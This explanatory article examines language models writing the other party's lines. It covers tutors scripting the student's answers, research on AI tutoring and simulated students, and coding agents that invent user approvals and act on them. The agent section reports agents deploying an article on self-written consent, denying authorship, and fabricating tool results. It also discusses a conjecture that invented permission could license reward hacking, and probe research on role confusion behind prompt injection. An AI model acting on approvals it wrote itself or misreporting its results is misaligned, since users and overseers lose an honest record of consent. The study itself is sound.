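Whether reply B fails to follow the instruction depends partly on who sent the instruction. To show that the model got it wrong, someone has to know what the sender intended as well as what the prompt and reply say.

Even if we know that a pupil was waiting, we cannot tell why the model wrote both sides. It may have taken the prompt as a request for a sample, begun a live lesson and failed to stop, or followed a trained preference for complete replies. All three could produce the same text. The mathematics and the hint show that the model could use the content of the instructions, but a model can do that while writing a sample, playing a tutor or just continuing a document about a tutor.

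Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation is also generated text and may sound plausible without describing what produced the script. Opus 5, for example, attributed its own invented text to the user. Private reasoning from before the reply is better evidence, if it is available. A note such as "the teacher wants a sample lesson" would support the explanation that the instructions were ambiguous. But a model's behaviour doesn't always match its reasoning, as when Opus 5 drafted a suitable reply and then failed to stop.

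Asking which reading a model followed may also wrongly assume that it settled on one before replying, as we usually suppose a person does. If Shanahan and colleagues' picture is right, a model can begin a reply that fits two readings and settle on one only as it writes. Twenty fresh replies to the fractions prompt might then include 15 opening questions and five scripts. Concluding from one of those scripts that the model understood the prompt as a request for a sample would be misleading, because the mixture better describes how the model responds to that wording.

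A different reading can still be a failure. In an ordinary chat window, the model has good reason to choose reply A, because OpenAI's default is an interactive setting and spoiling a lesson for a real pupil is the worse mistake. A model that understood every word and still wrote reply B for a waiting pupil would have misjudged its situation. Understanding the sentence about hints better wouldn't fix that, because the model needs to recognise that somebody else is there to answer.

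## What is lost when a tutor plays the student too?

When a tutor model writes the student's lines, the real student doesn't get to try the problem, make a mistake or explain an answer. In reply B, the scripted fractions lesson, the invented student does the work, so a real student could follow every step and still be unable to add 1/2 and 1/3 alone.

The tutor also loses information. A pupil who answers 2/5 needs the hint in the script. One who answers 1/6 has probably multiplied the fractions and needs a different hint, and one who answers 5/6 straight away needs a harder question. After writing reply B, the model still has no information about which of these pupils it is teaching.

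Reading a script can still be useful. A beginner who doesn't know how to start may learn from a worked example and then try another problem.

### What happens when students get the answers

The closest evidence comes from a school experiment on chatbots that give answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school mathematics students access to GPT-4 during practice. One group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, another used GPT Tutor, whose prompts were meant to protect learning, and a third practised without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints instead of direct answers.

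| Compared with students who had no AI | Grades during practice | Grades later, with no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm disappeared |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch" and then did worse without it. Students with GPT Tutor did far better than anyone else during practice, but afterwards their main benefit was avoiding this harm. Good work done with a tutor's help is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned anything. In reply B, the pupil contributed nothing to the perfect answer that ends the practice.

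This experiment tested answer-giving, not scripted sessions. Students with GPT Base could decide when to ask for an answer, whereas a pupil who receives reply B hasn't asked for one. A script might do less harm than a bare answer because it shows a mistake and corrects it. It might also do more harm, because even a pupil who wanted to make a first attempt loses the chance. Nobody seems to have compared scripts with bare answers.

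The wider concern that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning has persisted since GPT-4. In *From the Field*, FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of the growing evidence that they do, but adds that no single study settles how much harm this does.

### Training a tutor to hold back

Chat models are usually trained to give complete and immediate help, so developers who want a tutor to withhold answers have to work against that training. *LearnLM* (2024) describes one solution, from a team at Google. Schools and education companies had told the team they needed models that would run interactive exercises and follow instructions such as "do not give away the answer", even when a student tried to get around them. The team gave up on defining the right way to teach because it varies so much between ages, subjects and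 cultures. Instead, they trained for "pedagogical instruction following", which means teaching in whatever way the system prompt describes.

The training has two main steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, each example conversation starts with its own system prompt describing how its tutor behaves. The prompt has to be specific, because the model learns to ignore a vague one that doesn't help it predict the tutor's next words. In the second step, people rate the model's replies by how well they follow the system prompt, and these ratings guide reinforcement learning. The team found this step much more effective, because the ratings captured subtle differences in how a tutor interprets an instruction over a long conversation.

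To test the result, the team wrote 49 scenarios and had experienced tutors play the students. Each tutor held one conversation with LearnLM and one with a rival model, and other experts read both transcripts. The readers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average of 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model LearnLM was based on, by 13%.

The people who had played the students were less impressed. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and the other two models. One complained that it was too reluctant to give answers when the student clearly needed them. A tutor that holds back answers may seem better to someone reading the conversation than to someone taking part in it. The study can't show which group was right because it didn't measure what anyone learned.

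LearnLM still depends on a teacher or developer writing a good prompt. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) argues that prompts can't be relied on that heavily. Perczel and Chow work for Polygence, a company that pairs students with human tutors for long projects. In 2024 its staff built a tutor called PolyPilot by prompting GPT-4, and spent months revising the prompts as users ran into new situations. Even simple instructions, such as to ask fewer questions at a time or avoid long blocks of text, worked inconsistently. The staff tried several newer models and gave up on the approach in early 2025.

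Perczel and colleagues then turned to fine-tuning, drawing on 100,000 hours of the company's real tutoring sessions. They first compared human tutors with ordinary chat models:

| | Human tutors | Most chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of all the words | About 30% | 5–15% |
| Words in a tutor's turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions in a turn that asks any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |

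Part of this gap exists because the human sessions were spoken, while the chat models exchanged text with a simulated student. Fine-tuning still moved models closer to the human figures, doubling the student's share of the words and lengthening the conversations by half.

A pupil who is stuck needs help, so talking less isn't always better. *When Help is Unhelpful*, a 2026 preview by Zhang, Ross and colleagues from the Allen Institute for AI, introduces TutorMoments, a test of whether tutors can tell when to help and when to hold back. Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real lessons and marked points where the tutor should have offered support or made the work more demanding. The software gives a model the lesson up to one of these points. The model then writes three tutor turns, with two replies from a simulated student in between, and another model judges the tutor's choices.

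The researchers tried two prompts. The plain one told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring, and the detailed one explained when to support the student and when to challenge them. In the table, a tutor gets no credit for support or challenge if it also does too much of the student's thinking. The arrows run from the plain prompt to the detailed one.

| Tutor | Gives support when needed | Gives a challenge when needed | Avoids helping too much |
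|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
| Human tutors, no prompt | 46% | 18% | 50% |

The researchers had asked the teachers to pick out moments that tutors handled badly, so the low human scores don't mean that models are better teachers. The prompt had a notable effect, which seems to contradict the PolyPilot team's experience. The models are newer, though, and three turns are much easier to control than a project lasting months. The detailed prompt also described the behaviour that the judge was checking for. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting isn't enough to make a tutor's decisions consistently appropriate.

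### Would these tests notice a script?

LearnLM, TeachLM and TutorMoments all look at several turns of conversation, but none measures whether the tutor writes the student's lines. A tutor that does this could score lower in each of them without anyone recording why.

Perczel and colleagues point out that most tests of educational models score a single turn. These tests give the tutor a student's message and grade its reply, with no student there to respond. A judge who checks for correct mathematics, a good hint and encouragement would find all three in reply B. Penalizing the reply for revealing the answer would lower its score but, as with the tutors in RoleFUZZER, wouldn't show that the model had invented the student's lines.

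The LearnLM evaluation is more likely to catch this problem because a person plays the student and would notice if the tutor wrote their lines. In a similar comparison, *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), one language teacher complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers" and that "there was no interaction". That complaint was about answers, but the same teacher would presumably be even more annoyed if the model wrote both sides of the conversation.

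However, the LearnLM scenarios probably make scripts rare. The software always sends an opening message from the student, so the tutor never has to start from a set-up prompt alone. One of the sample system prompts also includes an instruction to respond as if the model is "messaging with the student". The fractions prompt has neither cue, so a good result on LearnLM's scenarios is weak evidence of how a model would handle it.

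TeachLM's measures could even give a script a good score. Suppose reply B is 150 words long and the invented student has 45 of them. Software that counts the whole turn as the tutor's words would show the real student saying almost nothing, but if it went by the speaker labels in the text, it would give the student 30%, the same share as with a human tutor. The question count wouldn't reveal much either, because it relies on question marks, and a script with three or four of them looks like an ordinary turn from a chat model.

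In TutorMoments, the model joins a real lesson partway through, so the transcript it receives usually contains many examples of two people taking turns. These should discourage scripts, as the supplied opening messages do in MiniMax's role-play test. If the model wrote a script anyway, the judge might well label it too much help. But when Zhang and colleagues compared their best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with teachers, it identified only 68% of the moments in which at least one teacher had seen too much help. If it missed the problem in a script, it could credit the tutor with challenging the student because the tutor had asked the invented student to explain an answer.

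A direct measure would be easy to add. The judge could record whether each tutor turn contains words attributed to the student. The researchers could then run the same prompts with and without an opening message from the student.

### The invented student suits the tutor

Reply B looks like skilled teaching partly because the same model wrote the problem, the mistake and the hint. The invented student makes an error that the tutor can explain, understands the explanation at once and gets the right answer on the second try. A real pupil might ignore the hint, guess, or say "ok" without understanding. Handling such replies is much of a tutor's job, and a script can leave them out.

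Models that play students tend to be too successful, even when they write only the student's part. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones in 382 online mathematics lessons. In each lesson, a human tutor helped a middle school student with a multiple-choice problem. The researchers gave a model the conversation up to the student's next turn, had it write that turn, and compared it with what the student had written.

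Given a simple instruction to act like a student, GPT-4.1 reproduced the real student's error in only 2.2% of the turns where the student had made one. That standard is strict, since even an experienced teacher can't predict every mistake. More revealingly, prompted models gave too many correct answers overall. They also asked for information too often and went off topic too rarely.

The simulated students were also wordier and tidier. Prompted with an example dialogue, GPT-4.1 averaged about 11 words a turn, compared with four for real students. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a reasoning model wrote a punctuated sentence that included its choice of answer.

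More information about the student helped less than one might expect. Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the student would behave in the lesson, including the student's errors, which is information no real simulator could have. With this summary, it matched 18.7% of the errors, but it still did worse on most other measures than much smaller models fine-tuned on real lessons. The smaller models gave answers that were too short and wrote in much the same way whichever student they simulated.

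A newer model still has this problem. In *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a student's earlier answers and tutoring conversations. The model made the same type of move as the real student, such as answering or asking a question, in about 50% of turns. The researchers' own method, which used a small Llama model trained on data from real students, reached 64%.

The tests of tutors produced similar evidence. Zhang and colleagues let their simulated student see the whole original lesson so that it would keep the real student's misconceptions, but it still learned unnaturally well. They therefore use the simulated student only to keep the conversation going and don't measure what it learns. Earlier work on simulated users also found that assistants are too helpful in that role.

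The student in reply B doesn't have to match any particular child, and 2/5 is a believable mistake. But the model could make the hint work, so the invented student's success is almost no evidence that the hint would have worked for a real pupil.

### Do two models make a better conversation than one?

An obvious alternative is to have one model write the tutor and another the student, so that neither controls the whole conversation. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea in counselling by examining whether patients respond to what the counsellor has just said. It compares human conversations with several collections of invented ones, some written by one model in a single pass and others by two separately prompted models taking turns.

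A language model labeled the patient's emotions at every turn. The human conversations come from ESConv, a public collection of text chats in which crowdworkers (people recruited online for small tasks) supported others with personal problems after some training.

| Collection | Who wrote the two sides | Patient ends in a positive state | Patient's mood never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Two people | 67% | 0.8% |
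| CACTUS | One model, single pass | 78% | 4.0% |
| Gong and colleagues' single-pass set | One model, single pass | 61% | 0.4% |
| SimPsyDial | Two models | 84% | 1.5% |
| Gong and colleagues' two-model set | Two models | 20% | 44% |

Using two models didn't reliably bring the conversations closer to the human ones. In one two-model collection the patients recovered too often, and in the other many stayed distressed throughout. The prompts and models differed between the collections, so the table can't isolate the effect of adding a second model.

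The endings also hide a more important difference. Gong and colleagues measured how much the counsellor's latest move helped to predict the patient's next state, beyond what the patient's current state already revealed. In the notation of information theory, this is

I(X; Y′ | Y)

Here X is the counsellor's strategy, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. Y is the patient's current level of distress, and Y′ is the level at the patient's next turn. A value of zero would mean knowing the strategy didn't improve the prediction. The researchers also corrected for the stage of the conversation, because two speakers who both follow a plan for recovery can appear to respond to each other when they are only keeping to the same schedule.

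In the human conversations, the corrected value was 0.039 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. That is small, but more than five times the 0.007 bits in a set that GPT-4o wrote in a single pass. The link was especially weak in the two-model collections. When Gong and colleagues repeated the measurement with the counsellor's emotional tone instead of the strategy, every invented collection scored well below the human one.

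More detailed instructions improved the overall shape of the conversations, for instance by making patients recover later, but barely changed how patients responded from one turn to the next. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern with three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the weakness isn't limited to GPT-4o.

This comparison has limits. The supporters in ESConv were not professional counsellors and talked about their own lives more than a professional would. The measure shows that one turn helps predict the next, but doesn't prove that one causes the other. And a good hint in a fractions lesson might have a more obvious effect than a supporter's reply in a counselling conversation.

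CACTUS used one model to write both sides because human judges had found those conversations more natural than the two-model ones. But a single model can make every reply fit the line before it, and readers may mistake this for responsiveness. The faults in the two-model conversations were easier to see. Gong and colleagues' patient model sometimes drifted into the counsellor's role, and the two models often failed to end the conversation.

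Researchers could run a similar check on the fractions script by replacing the tutor's hint with an irrelevant remark and letting the model write the rest. If the invented student still reached 5/6 just as often, the hint would have had little to do with the success.

### When people want both sides

A scripted conversation can still be useful. A teacher trainer may want what reply B provides, a short lesson in which trainees can see a common mistake and discuss the tutor's hint. The trainer reads the script before using it, so a student who is too convenient is easy to fix. The trainer can ask for a version in which the hint fails, or for three students who get 1/2 + 1/3 wrong in different ways.

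When a trainee tutor rehearses, the trainee plays the tutor and the model plays only the student. A model that wrote both sides would again take away the practice. Scarlatos and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both suggest simulated students as low-stakes practice for human tutors, and counsellors already train with simulated patients. The simulated student has to be more realistic than one in a sample lesson, because a trainee who practises with students who always understand the first hint will be poorly prepared for one who doesn't.

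Developers also need conversations for training and testing, but real counselling transcripts are private and expensive to prepare, and testing an unfinished tutor on real children is risky. An invented conversation may be good enough to check whether a tutor reveals the answer to a student who keeps demanding it, but it is much less suitable for estimating how much a class would learn. Gong and colleagues warn that a model trained on invented counselling conversations may learn when patients usually feel better without learning which replies helped them.

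Perczel and colleagues reduce this problem by training their simulated student on real students' words, which brought its message length and share of the conversation closer to those of people talking to GPT-4. Scarlatos and colleagues add that simulated students may represent some groups of children badly. They recommend checking for this first and testing any tutor with real students before schools use it widely.

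## What happens when an assistant writes the user's approval itself?

The assistant may act as though the user had agreed. This can do more harm with a coding agent than in a scripted lesson, where a pupil loses some practice, because the agent can edit files, run commands and publish websites. It often checks with the user first, but the check is useless if the agent also writes the user's answer. Several people reported this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 2026. In 2025, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had described invented user messages.

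### Instructions that nobody gave

Dwyer noticed two cases in late January 2026. In one, Dwyer had asked Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst typos or errors. The agent found five bad ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and republished the article.

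The other case did less damage. The agent hadn't finished a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered as Dwyer, "That's enough, thanks!", and added that Dwyer would look up the remaining routes by hand.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post by Young (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where no user was present. Young and another user had left Claude Code to check on training runs at intervals. Between checks, the agent sometimes wrote a message headed "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. Young saw this with the models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

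Someone else in the discussion had a similar experience with Opus 4.6. Claude had offered to commit some work (save it to the project's history) and update a file of standing instructions. Then a notice appeared that a background task had finished. The next text was "Yes, please commit", followed by an instruction to change one of the project's default settings. Claude had already read a file when the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed this. Claude agreed and said it had changed nothing.

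Dwyer collected more examples in April. In one, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own answer as the user's approval. The programmer recalled that several background commands had finished just after the question. In another, from Reddit, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is a powerful Nvidia processor) and later claimed that the user had given the instruction.

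The Cursor case from 2025 involved an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DonHopkins, a commenter on Hacker News, reported that the agent kept ending its replies with invented messages inside tags that marked them as the user's. Many praised the agent while the real user was furious with it. The agent also responded to these messages, and once began writing a large feature that the user had postponed.

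The user tried to solve this by announcing that only messages in capital letters were real, but this rule couldn't work because the model can type capital letters too. The agent agreed to the rule in capitals, then wrote a user message in capitals that reversed it.

These reports all come from people who happened to notice the problem, so they don't show how often it happens. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. An invented "yes" to something the user wanted anyway would be easy to miss.

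### Did the surrounding software cause it?

The program around an agent's model, often called a harness, runs the commands the model requests, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. At first, Dwyer suspected that Claude Code's harness was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's.

The user role in Claude Code is a poor guide to what a person typed. In *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026), a developer examined 17,305 entries with that role from 88 Claude Code threads. Tool results made up 86.4% of the entries. After removing these and other text inserted by the software, only 13.3% could plausibly have come from a person. The developer calls this a design choice, since Anthropic's API also handles tool results as user messages, but it means the role alone shows only that text came from outside the model.

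In May 2026, a Cursor user working with Opus 4.7 found replies in the conversation that they had never sent, including one choosing option B from a list the agent had offered. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a staff member confirmed that two bugs had contributed. Cursor sometimes treated a complete response as interrupted and prompted the model to continue it. The model also repeated the labels that Cursor puts around user messages, and these could pass for real ones. Together the bugs produced a loop that used up some of the user's paid allowance. Staff later wrote that newer versions should send far fewer false requests to continue, but that they were still tracking the invented messages.

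Software can attach the wrong label or call the model at the wrong moment, but it doesn't write a sentence about leaving typos alone, so the model must have written those words for some purpose. They could have been private reasoning, as Dwyer suggested, or an order to a subagent, a second copy of the model that handles part of a task. "Please deploy" might be such an order, and Dwyer suspected that Claude Code had begun to use subagents more. The flights message is harder to explain this way because it includes thanks to the agent and a promise to check a website by hand, which wouldn't normally appear in private reasoning or an order to a subagent.

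### A missed ending, or a bad beginning

The flights case looks more like a run-on turn, in which the agent asked a question, failed to stop, and wrote the reply that usually follows. Even a rare failure to stop becomes more likely to occur over a long session, and Young's monitoring loops gave the agent many turns with nobody replying. The heading "Human:" also fits this explanation, since Anthropic has used that word to label the user's side of a conversation. One participant in Young's discussion likewise suspected that the tags separating the speakers had failed, so Claude wrote as if it were inside the user's turn.

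The two commit cases fit less well. In both, the agent seems to have asked its question and ended its turn properly, and then a notice from a background task started a new turn. The notice didn't answer the question, but the model began the new turn by writing the user's answer itself. A more reliable end-of-turn token wouldn't prevent this, because the earlier turn had already ended.

A missed ending also doesn't explain why the agent told Dwyer, "that was your message". By then it was looking back at a finished conversation and had to work out who had written each part.

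### How does a model tell who is speaking?

A model may judge who wrote a piece of text largely by how it sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to measure which role the model internally assigns to each token. A probe trained on ordinary chats would not work for this, because user messages in those chats both carry the user label and sound like users, so the probe could learn either feature.

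Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of ordinary web text and put each passage under five labels in turn: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool output. The wording was identical every time, so the probe could learn only what the label did to the activations. For a token t with activations h_t, the probe estimates, for example,

userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

with a matching score for each of the other roles.

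They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b, and changed the labels while leaving the words alone. The table shows how strongly the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning:

| Labels on the conversation | Average score as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as the user's | 85% |

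When all the text carried the user label, the reasoning scored only 2% as user text. Although the probe had learned only the effect of labels, its scores followed the style of the text and hardly changed when the labels did.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 real conversations with four open models. When they relabelled the users' messages as tool output, the messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output. They conclude that these models represent text labelled with a role in much the same way as text that sounds like that role, and that style usually has more influence than the label when the two conflict. A plain statement of who is speaking can have a similar effect, which may be relevant to the messages headed "Human:".

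This can be reconciled with the finding by Li and colleagues that many models keep an internal mark of which turn a message is in. Li and colleagues compared identical messages, so there was no difference in style that could outweigh the label. The probe in the newer study also couldn't have learned anything if labels left no trace. Together, the results suggest that models register labels but often give them less weight than style.

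On this account, "Please deploy" sounds like a user, so a model looking back at the conversation attributes it to the user even if the label is correct. The invented text after "see the below —", which Opus 5 attributed to its users, could be another example. The agent in the commit case agreed that the approval wasn't the user's, but only after the user pointed this out, which is weak evidence that it could have noticed the mistake on its own.

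The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. Ye and colleagues studied models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, none of them Claude models. They relabelled users' messages as tool output, whereas the agent's invented approvals may have been in the assistant's own turn. Their probes also assume that each role corresponds to a direction in the activations, although the readings predicted how models behaved in separate security tests. And judging by style explains only why a model accepts an invented approval as the user's, not why it wrote the approval.

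So the three explanations are compatible, and each seems to cover a different part of the problem. The model can write a user's line after missing its stopping point or after a notice restarts it, the harness can mislabel that line, and the line's style can make the mistake persist. The raw record of Dwyer's session, with all its labels, would show whether the software was at fault.

### What Anthropic has changed

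Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an explanation of these reports, but it has changed Claude Code in ways that address them. According to Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.205, notices about background tasks now include an explicit statement to the model that no human input has occurred, to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". This problem closely matches the two commit cases, in which a background task finished between the question and the invented "yes", though Anthropic doesn't mention any user's report in the notes.

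Another fix corrected a real labelling fault in Claude Code, which had been treating automatic messages from other programs (scheduled tasks and webhooks) as if someone had typed them. According to Anthropic, these messages now count as task notifications and can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, a setting in which software decides whether most actions may go ahead.

*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), an independent review of 58 releases between 21 May and 19 July, describes both changes as part of a wider effort to separate the user's permission from other messages. For instance, a message passed on from another session no longer carries the user's permission. An agent can still assign work to a subagent, but the subagent doesn't treat the assignment as human approval.

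These fixes support more than one explanation. The change to scheduled tasks corrected a label, so the software was partly at fault. The change to background notices added a sentence for the model to read, which suggests that models couldn't always tell from the labels that nobody had replied. Neither change shows how common invented approvals were, and nobody seems to have published counts from before and after the fixes.

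### Other gaps that models fill

Agents can invent a tool's output in much the same way. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises complaints from users whose agent had requested several commands at once. When one command failed, the harness cancelled the others and left their results blank. The model sometimes filled the blanks with plausible results, such as a report that a test had passed, and in one complaint it also invented a user instruction. The page relies on users' reports, and its author sells a handbook on such failures, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often.

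A model can make up a result in much the same way as it makes up an approval. In both cases it needs text from elsewhere, doesn't have it, and writes what would normally appear there. A real result can also become misleading later. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents Claude Code summaries that recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, which later sessions relied on without checking.

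OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a 2024 report on the model's risks and testing, describes a spoken version of this problem. In rare cases, the voice model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one recording, it exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. GPT-4o produces speech directly, so when it continues the conversation as the user, it can also copy the user's voice.

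OpenAI trained the model to speak only in a small set of approved voices. It also added a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and stops the conversation if the voice doesn't match the chosen one. In OpenAI's internal tests, this caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. There is no equivalent check for text, because a "yes" from the model and a "yes" from the user are the same characters, so the software has to keep a reliable record of where each one came from.

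### Why a fabricated approval is more serious

A user's approval gives an agent permission to do what it proposed. If a tutor writes reply B, the scripted fractions lesson, the pupil can still ask for another problem and try that one. If an agent deletes a database on an approval it wrote itself, the deletion may be impossible to undo. The user is also less likely to be watching, since people often leave agents to work so they don't have to supervise every step. Anyone who later reads the conversation may find what looks like the user's consent.

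An invented "yes" isn't always enough for an agent to act. By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file, and text in the conversation can't answer that prompt. Dwyer had turned such prompts off months earlier, so the agent could publish as soon as it had written the approval itself.

Auto mode is an intermediate case, in which a second model decides whether riskier actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own text. An approval in the assistant's turn should therefore not affect the decision. But an approval could still count if the harness recorded it as the user's, so a wrong label can be dangerous even if the agent isn't confused.

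Some readers told Dwyer to give the agent less access. Dwyer thought this missed the point, because people learn how far to trust an agent from the kinds of mistakes it makes, and inventing the user's orders is a different kind of mistake from misjudging a command. The advice is still sound, since less access limits the damage from any mistake. But it wouldn't correct the record of who asked for what, and an agent with very little access can still spend hours working from an instruction the user never gave.

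### Could invented permission excuse a shortcut?

A participant in Young's discussion worried that the fault could develop into something worse. Models sometimes reward hack, meaning they earn a high score in a way their developers didn't intend, for instance by skipping a test that their code would fail. A model trained to follow instructions has a reason not to skip a test that the user wants. But if it first writes a message in which the user allows this, that reason is gone, and it can skip the test while appearing to follow instructions.

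This is a conjecture that nobody in the discussion tested. During reinforcement learning, the model would have to invent permission at least occasionally, the invented permission would have to make it more likely to take the shortcut, and the scoring would have to reward the result without penalising the invention. Training could then reinforce both the shortcut and the invented permission, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

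The reported cases give the idea little support. The flights message fits best, because it excused the agent from finishing its search, whereas "Please deploy" gave the agent an extra job. In some of the invented messages in the Cursor case, the supposed user scolded the agent and threatened to stop using it, which is hard to explain as a way of getting permission.

Even many examples of a model writing the user's approval wouldn't show that it tends to excuse its own actions, because real users approve most requests. Anthropic reports that people accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A model that simply predicted the user's next message would therefore also write "yes" most of the time.

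A better test would give agents tasks with and without a tempting shortcut, then compare the user replies they invent with what real users write at the same points. If the invented users approved shortcuts much more often than real ones, imitation alone would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also check whether the difference grew during reinforcement learning, as the conjecture predicts.

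## How can builders keep a model to its own turn?

A clearer prompt is the best remedy for a scripted session, while a run-on turn usually needs a correct template or a stop sequence. No known remedy reliably prevents a model from mistaking its own text for the user's, but builders can make the mistake much less dangerous by taking approvals from a channel the model can't write to. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from individual reports and from how the software works, not from experiments.

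| Remedy | Scripted session | Run-on turn | Misattributed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | Often helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| A real first message from the user | Probably helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| Correct chat template | Little effect | Fixes one cause | Fixes some wrong labels |
| Stop sequence | Works if it matches the script's labels | Works if it matches the label | Keeps some invented messages out of the record |
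| Length limit | Shortens the script | Shortens the output | No effect |
| Separate approval channel | No effect | No effect | Blocks the action but not the confusion |

### Rewriting the fractions prompt

The original prompt describes "the tutor" and "the student" from the outside. A pupil who wants a lesson could paste this into a chat window instead:

> You are a patient maths tutor and I am your student. I am a real person and will type my own answers. Teach me to add fractions. Ask one question at a time, and end your message after the question. If my answer is wrong, give me a hint and let me try again. For now, write only your first message.

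The new version addresses the model as "you" throughout, so no sentence reads like a stage direction. Mollick and Mollick use the same rule in a prompt that helps people design their own tutors. The finished tutor prompt must be in the second person and open with "You are an AI tutor". The results for Opus 5 suggest that second-person wording alone isn't always enough.

The Opus 5 results give the most support to telling the model that someone else is there to reply, for example with "I am your student" or "will type my own answers."

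Builders can replace "waits" in a prompt with "End your message after the question", because a model can't wait but can end its turn. Mollick and Mollick's prompt for creating simulations has a stricter version of the instruction to wait, adding "Do not move on until the student responds" after every question. A model can still follow that instruction by writing the student's response itself and then moving on.

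"Write only your first message" describes the reply rather than the whole session, so a model that writes out a complete lesson is no longer following the instruction. This line suits a prompt that someone pastes once, but in a system prompt it might make the model keep greeting the pupil, because the model receives the system prompt again on every turn. "Write one message at a time" is safer there. A system prompt should also say "the user is your student" instead of "I am your student", since the pupil didn't write it.

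### Does it help to forbid it?

Developers have had mixed results with instructions such as "do not simulate". After Gemini wrote the user's next message, one person in *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt* told it to write only its own responses, added "Do not simulate user's prompts", and found that this helped somewhat. The team making the Unity game put a similar ban in their prompt, but GPT-3.5 still sometimes talked to itself.

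These reports can't show how well bans work, because nobody counted failures with and without a ban, and the Gemini user had also lowered the length limit.

A ban also leaves out where the missing lines will come from. "Do not write the student's answers, because the student will type them" includes both the ban and the source of the answers. Mollick and Mollick do something similar in a prompt for planning classroom activities, where "Do not play the role of the instructor" comes just before an instruction to wait for the instructor's response. A ban is worth including because it takes only a few words, but it shouldn't be the only sign that a real person is present.

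### Give the model something to answer

A builder who controls the software should put the set-up in the system prompt and begin with a real message from the pupil, such as "Hi, I'm ready", so that the model has something to answer. The evidence for this is indirect, and the pizza-bot case supports it only weakly.

Some products need the tutor to speak first. The builder can write the greeting and first question by hand, show them to the pupil, and store them as the tutor's first message. The model then has no chance to write both sides of the conversation at the opening, and when the pupil replies, it receives an example of two people taking turns.

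The software mustn't call the model again before the user replies. Hugging Face explains that its text-generation pipeline treats a final assistant message as unfinished, so it removes the token that ends the message and has the model continue. This lets a programmer supply the first words of an answer. But if the final message is a tutor's and ends with "What is 1/2 + 1/3?", the model loses the sign that the tutor's turn is over and may well supply the pupil's answer.

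### Templates

Builders who run open models themselves should let the software apply the model's own template instead of typing the markers by hand. Even then, special tokens can appear twice if a program applies the template to get text and then tokenizes that text, because the tokenizer may add tokens that the template already supplied. Hugging Face warns that this duplication makes the model perform worse.

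The string should also end differently for training than for generating a reply. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that a training example should be a complete conversation, including the assistant's reply and its end marker. A request for a new reply should instead stop where the assistant's turn begins. Builders can easily check this by printing the finished string before sending it to the model.

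A correct template won't stop a scripted session, and users of a hosted model usually can't inspect the template at all.

### Stop sequences

When a developer sets a stop sequence, the software checks after each new token whether the text contains that string. If it does, the software ends generation and leaves the string out of the reply. OpenAI's Chat Completions API allows up to four stop sequences, and the match has to be exact.

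Suppose the tutor model writes this:

> What is 1/2 + 1/3?
> User: Is it 2/5?

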